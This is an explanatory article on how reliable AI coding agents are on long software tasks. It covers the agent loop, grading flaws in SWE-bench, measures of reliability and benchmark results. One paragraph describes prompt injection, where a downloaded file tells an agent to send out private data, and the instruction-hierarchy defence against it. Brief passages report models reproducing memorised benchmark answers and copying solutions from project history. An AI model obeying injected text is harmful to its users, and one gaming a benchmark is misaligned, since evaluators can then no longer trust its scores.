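# How reliable AI coding agents are on long software tasks, and how much the wording of instructions matters

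## What a coding agent reads and does, and what reliability means

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on a software project through tools. It can search, read and edit files and run commands and tests, and it continues until it judges the task finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A developer's instructions can run from one sentence to several pages, and the agent may then take hundreds of steps without further help. Anyone relying on an agent needs to know how often it completes long tasks correctly and how much the result depends on the wording of the instructions. The common claim that agents are "sensitive to prompts" is too vague to test as it stands, so this section first describes what happens between the instruction and the final answer.

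### The loop

A language model by itself only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex acts on that text. Codex assembles the text the model should see and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, Codex runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, which ends the turn.

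The program around the model is the harness (some papers say "scaffold"). It supplies the tools and the built-in instructions, and it controls what the model sees. According to UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, course slides from August 2026, the model picks the next step, the harness checks whether policy allows it, and the operating system runs it. Nothing on the disk changes until the harness acts. The slides also report that the software company LangChain kept the same model, changed the harness, and raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, from 52.8 to 66.5. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and the harness together. LangChain's changes included the harness's own instructions, so some of the gain may be due to wording.

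The loop for a typical bug is short. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code is told to fix some failing tests. It might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. An attempt, from instruction to final answer, is called a run, and the record of its steps and results, in order, is its trajectory. The final message is a poor guide to what happened. Anthropic's engineers, writing about agent evaluation, give the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked, when success depends only on whether the database holds a reservation. In the basic loop, the model's output alone determines when work stops. LangChain's original agent would write a solution, reread its code, decide it looked fine and stop without running it.

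### What the model can see

At each step the model works from its context, which is the text the harness gives it. The context has a maximum length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's own output uses up part of it. File contents and command results fill it quickly. When the text passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a much shorter version of the conversation so far, which is called compaction. Claude Code does the same, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the summary keeps the user's requests and the key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early on. This is one reason long tasks differ from short ones, since a condition the user typed at the start may no longer be in the context when the agent reaches the step where it matters.

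The user's request, meaning the text that states the task, is only a small part of the context. In Codex a good deal comes before it:

- a system message, the definitions of the tools, and the instructions that ship with the harness;
- a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission;
- standing instructions, which Codex gathers from several places, with the more specific ones later;
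- the current folder and the type of command line.

Tool output comes after the request in the text the agent reads, and it keeps growing. Many of the standing instructions are in a file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, where a team writes its commands, conventions and safety rules for any agent that works on the project. Claude Code also writes its own notes as it works, and Anthropic tells users to check those notes if the agent follows a rule the users never wrote. An experiment that rewords only the request leaves all this other text unchanged, so its result holds for that particular text.

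These texts can conflict, and some of them come from strangers. A web page or downloaded file may contain an instruction to send private data somewhere, an attack known as prompt injection. The 2024 paper *The Instruction Hierarchy* compares a model that treats all text alike to an operating system that gives every program full control of the machine, and it proposes the remedy that operating systems use, levels of privilege. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, then those of the user. Tool output has no authority by default, and the model should treat any commands inside it as information.

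For coding agents this line is hard to draw, because a project's legitimate instructions also live in files. According to OpenAI, a user who asks for a new feature implicitly gives authority to AGENTS and README files and to relevant comments in the code. The model must largely judge for itself how much authority each text has, based on where it came from. An AGENTS.md in the project folder, for example, deserves more trust than a stray text file among the downloads.

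Training a model to respect the ranking is hard, partly because the model can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on purpose-built conflicts between instructions and raised its average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models in public use do not yet fully match the Model Spec. A model is more likely to obey an instruction that ranks higher, but it may still not do so.

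### How SWE-bench grades an agent

Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, and its successors. Each SWE-bench task pairs a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the code change programmers made to resolve it. The agent receives the report or request and the code as it stood before that change. Two sets of tests then grade the result, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other already passes on the old code and should continue to pass, which guards against damage elsewhere. The agent cannot see the tests while it works, and it gets credit only if all of them pass. The resolution rate is the share of tasks that earn credit. SWE-bench Verified, from 2024, is a set of 500 tasks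 that OpenAI selected after engineers reviewed 1,699 for unfair tests and vague descriptions.

Such grading is cheap and repeatable, and it makes mistakes in both directions.

Some wrong fixes pass the tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audits 39 sources on what a passing test proves. It distinguishes plausible patches, which pass the tests, from correct ones, which do what the software should do. In one study it examines, PatchDiff, researchers ran all the developers' available tests on 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, and 68 failed. The researchers then generated new inputs and found 260 patches that behaved differently from the human fix, though such a difference is not necessarily an error. When people inspected 77 of these patches, they judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide on the other 51. The 68 failures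 are therefore firmer evidence of wrong fixes than the 260 differences.

One remedy is stricter tests, but these can have flaws of their own. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests for code that the original tests never run and for fixes that only look correct. Wu and colleagues report that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had passed before. But in a first version, the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on peculiarities of the reference solution, and the researchers had to revise or remove them.

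The original tests also reject some good fixes. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One task, from the code checker pylint, has tests that import a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a sound fix that uses another name fails. The percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with, but the flawed tasks still number about 82, a sixth of the 500.

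Models may also pass tasks by remembering the answers. OpenAI got models from three companies, including its own, to reproduce reference fixes or task descriptions word for word, so at least some of the answers had been in their training data. It recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

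Even a sound test measures only part of an agent's work. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches that agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, sometimes only for poor style. Because the tests run on the finished code, the resolution rate also doesn't show what the run cost or whether the agent ignored an instruction along the way.

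### One bug, four changes of wording

Suppose a program's search command crashes when the user enters nothing. The plainest request is "The search command crashes on empty input. Fix it." Here are four ways to change what the agent reads.

| Kind of change | What the agent reads | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Style change | "Hi, could you please fix the search command? It's crashing whenever the input is empty." | Tone and word order; the facts are the same |
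| Information change | "The search command crashes on empty input. Make it print no results and exit normally. Other searches must work as before." | The agent now has facts about the result the user wants |
| Work instruction | "The search command crashes on empty input. Fix it. Compare two possible fixes before you edit anything." | The way of working; the wanted result is the same |
| Standing rule | The plain request, plus a line in AGENTS.md: "Ask before changing any command's options or output." | A rule that holds for this task and every later one |

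Changing the style of an instruction should not affect how well a coding agent performs. If an agent succeeds less often because an instruction is polite or its clauses are in a different order, the agent is fragile.

An information change settles something the plain request leaves open, such as what an empty search should do. The program could print nothing, list every record or show an error message, and the hidden tests may accept only one of these. A human programmer would also do better with the fuller version, so it makes little sense to count the improvement as a weakness of the agent. The wording in the table follows a sample request in the UT Austin slides, which advise developers to state the behaviour a user should see, add the constraints that can't be found in the code, and let the agent find the rest. Benchmark flaws can inflate the benefit of extra information. On the pylint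 task, adding the function's name could turn a failure into a pass even if the agent programmed no better.

A work instruction may help, or it may only make the run longer and more expensive, so a study of one should report cost alongside success. A study of a standing rule should first measure whether the agent still follows the rule late in a long run, and whether the rule interferes with tasks it was never meant for. The same words can be either kind of instruction. For example, "Run the full test suite before finishing" is a work instruction when a user types it once and a standing rule when it is in AGENTS.md.

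Real edits often mix these kinds. Someone who shortens a request may drop a fact without noticing, in which case an experiment on brevity also tests the effect of missing information.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do at all, while reliability is whether it will do it every time and how bad the result is when it fails. Two agents can both score 50% on a benchmark and differ in reliability. A steady agent always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, while an erratic one has an even chance on every task. In five runs at a task, the erratic agent has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 3% chance of succeeding all five times. A developer soon learns which work to give the steady agent, but somebody has to check everything the erratic one does.

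A single success rate hides this difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering and divide reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or getting the same result in repeated runs;
- robustness to rephrased instructions, failing tools and altered data formats;
- predictability, meaning that the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
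- safety, in the narrow sense of limited harm when something goes wrong.

They leave safety out of their overall score, since an average would bury a rare catastrophe under many harmless runs. (The formulas come in the next section.)

The group tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and ran every task five times. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it consistently. Most coped well with broken tools, but they differed widely in how they handled a simple paraphrase, even though a paraphrase looks like the easier test. None of the tasks were software work. One benchmark consists of general assistant tasks and the other simulates customer service, and each was run with a single harness. The figures may therefore not hold for coding agents, though the division of reliability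 into parts carries over better.

The distinction between capability and reliability matters when an agent completes a task in some runs but not others. It matters little when the agent always succeeds, because it is then both capable and reliable, or when it always fails, because its consistency is then of no use. How much it matters also depends on human oversight. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but still be unacceptable when it runs alone.

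The evidence on these questions comes from several kinds of study. Theoretical studies calculate how small risks of error add up over many steps, and benchmarks measure how often agents succeed as tasks get longer. Researchers read trajectories to find where a run went wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute analysed almost 6,400 of them because average pass rates leave out how agents behave and fail. Controlled experiments test whether the wording caused a failure by changing one text and holding the rest fixed. Records of everyday use and incident reports cover real work, but usually have no comparison group. Trials of remedies test whether a change in the set-up makes agents more reliable.

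## Theory and measures of reliability over a long task

### When every step must succeed

The simplest theory of long tasks treats a run as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what came before, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99.5% of its steps right would therefore complete a 200-step task about 37% of the time.

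*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for task length. An agent with step accuracy p reaches a success rate s on tasks of about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would hardly show on a benchmark of short tasks, lets the agent handle tasks about ten times as long.

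Steps are hard to count in real software work because one agent may use a single command to make edits that another makes in ten. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a task by the time a human expert needs for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the best models was doubling about every seven months.

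The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) applied the chain of steps to these results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assuming a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. The chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/T), where T is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

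For any required success rate q, the longest suitable task is ln(q) / ln(0.5) times T:

| Required success rate | Longest task, as a share of T | If T is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 99% | 0.014 | about 9 minutes |

On this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person a few minutes. The 50% horizon has to double about six times before the 99% horizon reaches ten hours. Ord estimated that this would take about four years at the pace of early 2025.

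### Repairs and clusters of mistakes

The formula assumes that one wrong step ruins the run, but a coding agent can often recover by running the tests, reading the error message and fixing the faulty line. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its steps wrong but later repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes. Only 0.2% of steps then do lasting damage, and the chance of completing 200 steps is 67%, compared with 2% if the agent repaired nothing. Success on a long task therefore depends on the rate of unrepaired mistakes. Repairs also add steps, which is one reason a long trajectory is a misleading sign of failure.

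Kwa and colleagues saw some of this in a sample of failed runs. Newer models adapted to their mistakes much more often than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback, and an agent has little reason to fix a mistake that no test exposes.

Steps are not independent either. An agent that gets 99.5% of steps right makes one mistake per 200-step run on average. If the mistakes are independent, 63% of runs contain at least one. But if one misunderstanding at the start typically causes ten mistakes, the same number of mistakes falls in about a tenth of the runs, and the rest contain none. The average accuracy per step is therefore not enough to predict how often an agent finishes.

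Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary in which each word stood for a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had all the knowledge they needed and no planning to do. Nearly all got the first step right, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on.

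To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so length alone did them little harm. But the more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully fix this, while deleting the old history helped. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not self-condition. The effect matters most in tasks where an agent can still recover from an error, because under the pⁿ formula the first error already fails the run.

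In another test, models with reasoning had to add up as many numbers as they could in one turn while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula, those lengths correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the results show that small differences in step accuracy lead to large differences in the length of task a model can complete. Adding numbers is very different from programming, where actions vary in difficulty and an agent can undo many of its errors.

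The shape of the decline also differs between agents. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 trajectories on decision-making tasks, compared three curves for each combination of model and task. The pⁿ curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold length and then dropped, so a good record on shorter tasks doesn't predict the drop.

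### Easy and hard tasks in one average

Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.6, which has horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, according to METR data listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Agents therefore do worse on short tasks, and better on long ones, than they would if their risk of failure were constant.

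Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve, to METR's data. Its parameter k describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted, based on this analysis, that the constant rate was probably wrong.

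The correction matters greatly at high reliability. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is about ten minutes under the half-life model and 37 seconds under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. The data aren't enough to tell which curve is right, so nobody has a trustworthy figure for the length of task that agents complete 99% of the time.

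A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if an agent's risk of failing at each step never falls during a task. Suppose step accuracy is always 99.9% on half the tasks and 98% on the other half. At 200 steps the average success rate is 42%. At 400 steps a single constant risk for all tasks would give 17%, but the actual average is 34%, because the easy tasks supply nearly all the successes. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

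Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the problem is general. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as with Opus 4.6, a risk that falls, stays constant or rises during each task can fit the curve equally well, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. More tasks of the same kind would not help distinguish these cases, but repeated runs of each task can. If the risk within each task is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task. By the same reasoning, the horizon for four successes in four runs should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites a fit to METR's data in which it is shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Within this model, that corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which means the risk rises during a task, the opposite of what the simpler analysis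 suggested.

Even this assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The 24-step problems were identical to the first halves of the 48-step problems. Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b fell by more than 30 percentage points when its chains grew from 48 to 96 steps. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, not from the request for more answers. These are small models on an artificial task, but the experiment shows that p can depend on n, and that material an agent doesn't need for a step can make the step harder.

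### METR's latest time horizons

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained, and the people who set the times had little prior knowledge of each one. A two-hour task is therefore closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could.

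In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most stayed within their earlier margins of error. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, has one of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved so much of the benchmark that few tasks were left to show where it fails. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

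METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a program can check the answer, but were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

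The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) found that a systematic error in them as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Equal ratios of human time also don't mean equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so it rises much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast agents improve than of whether a given agent will complete a particular four-hour job.

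### Success once and success every time

Real agents fall somewhere between always solving the same tasks and having the same chance of success on every task. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, independently each time, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. Pass@k suits a developer who can recognise a good result and discard the rest, while pass^k suits one who runs the agent on the same kind of job every night and wants every result to be right.

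A third measure, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at the task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Researchers compute all three for each task and then average over tasks. Here are two agents that both succeed in 90% of their runs:

| | Average success | Pass@5 | Pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at random, with a 10% chance on every task | 90% | over 99.9% | 59% | 0.64 |
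| Always fails the same tenth of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |

The random agent looks better by pass@5 and much worse by pass^5.

For a task that has been run repeatedly, pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k recorded runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. It is a mistake to compute pass^5 by raising a benchmark's average success rate to the fifth power, which gives 59% for both agents.

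On METR's tasks, agents repeat their failures more often than chance would suggest. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, while a model that treats runs as independent predicts about 60%. Some of an agent's unreliability therefore comes from particular tasks, and rerunning those tasks will not help.

Outcome consistency also comes out too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task should score 0, but with five runs per task it scores 0.2 on average. This is mainly because, by luck alone, the results split four to one on almost a third of tasks and all five match on a sixteenth.

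### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They split consistency, robustness, predictability and safety into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Part | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
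| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of changes that would turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | Falls from 1 as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with altered data formats and tool names ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on paraphrased instructions ÷ accuracy on the originals, capped at 1 |
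| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a successful run has higher stated confidence than a failed one |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, in tasks that have one |

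The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability.

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One benchmark was GAIA, with 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and doing some calculation. The other was the airline set of τ-bench, in which the agent serves customers. That set has 50 tasks, but earlier work had found errors in 24 of them, so the group kept the other 26. Each model ran every original task five times and also received five paraphrases of it, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences.

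Overall reliability improved slightly over 24 months, mostly on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run, but in a different order. The models' stated confidence moved closer to their actual success rate, especially for Claude models. On GAIA, however, the models got no better at recognising which of their answers were wrong, so a user would know roughly how many answers to distrust but not which ones. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

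When instructions were paraphrased, most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that customer-service tasks like τ-bench's allow few valid sequences of actions, which limits the damage from a misreading, whereas on an open-ended task a slightly different reading can lead the agent to a different search, and the error then grows.

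The models' good record with broken tools is less impressive because the test was mild. According to the published pseudocode, the test software made 20% of calls fail, then automatically retried each failed call up to three times. The first, second and third retries had a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so the agent saw only about 2% of calls fail.

At least one published paraphrase changes the information in the task as well as the wording. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The paraphrase names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. If other paraphrases dropped details, some of the measured loss would come from missing information and not from style.

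The group set the models' random variation to zero where it could, which may make them look more consistent than they are in normal use. The study is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds. It included no software tasks and used only one harness per benchmark, so it does not show how much rewording an instruction hurts a coding agent's performance. A coding agent can take many paths through a task, as agents can on GAIA, but it can also run tests that reveal when it has misread the instructions.

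### Telling a change of wording from chance

An agent that gives different results on identical requests will also give different results on reworded ones, whether or not the wording matters. Suppose a developer tries two wordings on the same bug, with five runs each. The agent could succeed four times with the first wording and twice with the second even if the wording made no difference.

By Fisher's exact test, this result is weak evidence that the wording matters. If the wording made no difference, the six successes would fall at random among the ten runs, and there are 210 equally likely ways to place them. The first wording gets four successes in 50 of these and five in another 5. The second wording leads by at least as much in another 55. The probability of a gap at least this large is therefore 110/210, or about 0.52. With five runs each, only a gap of at least four successes, such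 as five against one, falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 80% and 60% success on one task, the developer would need about 80 runs with each wording.

Even 160 runs would only settle the matter for that one bug. A general claim about a wording needs many tasks, and each task should receive both wordings. Otherwise one wording may simply get the easier tasks. Pairing also removes much of the noise that comes from differences in difficulty. Imagine 100 tasks, each run once per wording:

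- 60 succeed with both wordings and 25 fail with both;
- 12 succeed only with the first wording;
- 3 succeed only with the second.

The totals are 72 and 63 successes. In a test that treats them as two unrelated groups, the probability of a gap at least this large by chance is about 0.17. A paired test uses only the 15 tasks where the results differ. If each of those tasks is equally likely to go either way, the probability of a split of 12 to 3 or more uneven is about 0.035.

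Results can differ between runs of the same task even when the wording stays the same, so changed results are not in themselves evidence of sensitivity to wording. If an agent succeeds with probability p, two such runs give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. A study that rewords every request and finds that 18% of results change may have measured only this variation between runs. Such a study needs repeated runs with the original wording as a baseline.

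Repeated runs also reveal effects that cancel out in the average. If a paraphrase lowers success from 90% to 50% on half the tasks and raises it from 50% to 90% on the other half, the average stays at 70% and prompt robustness is a perfect 1, even though the wording affects success on every task. The cap at 1 also distorts the score, because chance differences can push it below 1 but never above. Even an agent unaffected by wording will therefore tend to score slightly less than 1, particularly on a benchmark as small as τ-bench's 26 tasks.

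Zhao's paper addresses each problem with tests that can compare two wordings as well as two task lengths. To test for an average effect, the researcher takes the difference in success rate between the two wordings on each task. If the wording has no effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the researcher flips the signs at random thousands of times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. To detect effects in opposite directions, Zhao estimates the average of (p − q)², where p and q are a task's true success rates with the two wordings. The estimate removes the part due to chance by comparing how often two runs with the same wording both succeed with how often two runs with different wordings both succeed. The average is 0.16 in the example of the cancelling paraphrase, and it would be 0 if wording had no effect on any task.

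This second estimate requires at least two runs of each task with each wording. For the average effect alone, a fixed number of runs gives the most precise estimate when spread over as many tasks as possible. The runs must also be independent, so it is unwise to run the two wordings on different days, because the provider may change something in between. Zhao shuffled all the requests and submitted them together.

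A single polite request can't represent politeness in general, so a study of style needs several versions of each style. Researchers should also choose their main comparison in advance. If they compare 20 rewordings that have no effect with the original, each in an independent test at the 0.05 threshold, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to matter.

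## Benchmark results as tasks and sessions get longer

The formulas above predict that success falls as work gets longer, but only tests on real software can show how far. Some benchmarks consist of single large tasks. Others require a series of changes to code the agent wrote, and in one group's tests a simulated user edits the code while the agent works. An agent can do well on one kind of long work and badly on another.

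### One large task

Large open-source projects often debate a major change in a written proposal before anyone writes the code. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns 100 such proposals from 29 projects into tasks. The agent gets the proposal, about 5,000 words on average, and the code as it stood before the change. It has one attempt and six hours. The projects average 2.4 million lines of code, and the developers' solutions changed about 5,500 lines. Hidden tests check the program's behaviour from outside, so the agent can organise its code differently from the developers.

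The group tested 28 agents, pairing six models from 2026 with five harnesses (two of the 30 pairs were unavailable). Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 14% of tasks both in Claude Code and in mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler harness. The average was 3.4%. Partial progress was also limited, with Opus 5 in Claude Code fully implementing 26% of the proposals' sections.

Peng and colleagues used fixed rules and a language model judge to divide the blame for each failure among phases of the work. About a third of the blame went to finding the right code, just over a quarter to editing it, and only about 6% to misunderstanding the proposal. Agents usually found some of the places that needed changing but missed others. Depending on the agent, they changed between 37% and 65% of the existing files that the developers had changed. These figures use the developers' solution as the standard, so an agent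 that solved the task correctly by changing other files would also seem to have missed some.

Three of the agents were then given a list of files and a description of programming interfaces, both taken from the developers' solution. Scores rose from 14% to 34% for Opus 5 in Claude Code, from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and from 1% to 17% for DeepSeek V4 Flash in the harness OpenCode. This was a lot of help, and the gains suggest that much of the difficulty lay in working out what to change and where. Some of the gain may come from learning names that the hidden tests rely on, as in the pylint task.

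Agents do far better on DeepSWE, whose tasks are also large. It has 113 tasks covering 91 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The designers wrote the tasks from scratch, so agents can't have memorised a published solution. Each configuration runs the whole set four times. The requests are short. One example in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* is to let array slices in a small programming language take a step size. GPT-5.5 led at that time with 70%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 58%. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, six newer or updated models score between 67% and 74%. Astra scores highest with 74.1%, but Opus 5 has 73.7%, and that gap is too small to show which is better on 113 tasks.

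*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 48 tasks, each of which requires making all the changes between two releases of a Python project. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of them, compared with 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The paper's text gives 25% as the best score, but its table lists GLM-4.7 at 39.6% in one harness and 4.2% in another. Each task accounts for about two percentage points, so only large differences between scores are meaningful. The tasks that no agent solved combined an average of 15 pull requests (separately submitted changes), while the easiest group averaged fewer than two.

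The averages below, which come from Peng and colleagues and Le and colleagues, put the four benchmarks side by side:

| Benchmark | Lines changed in the human solution | Files changed | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 38 | 3 | GPT-5.2: 72.8% |
| DeepSWE | 1,670 | 12 | Opus 5: 73.7% |
| SWE-EVO | 611 | 21 | GPT-5.2: 22.9% |
| LoLBench | 5,499 | 65 | Opus 5: 14% |

The number of files fits these results better than the amount of code, since DeepSWE's solutions are almost three times as long as SWE-EVO's. File count is only a rough guide, because the rows use different models and harnesses, but it agrees with the failures on LoLBench. Building one coherent feature seems to be easier for an agent than making many changes scattered through a system it has to search. When there is no existing code to search, the newest models do well. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2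 led Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), which tests whether models can build whole web applications from scratch. It scored 83.5% and took about 41 minutes and $22 per test.

### A chain of changes to the same code

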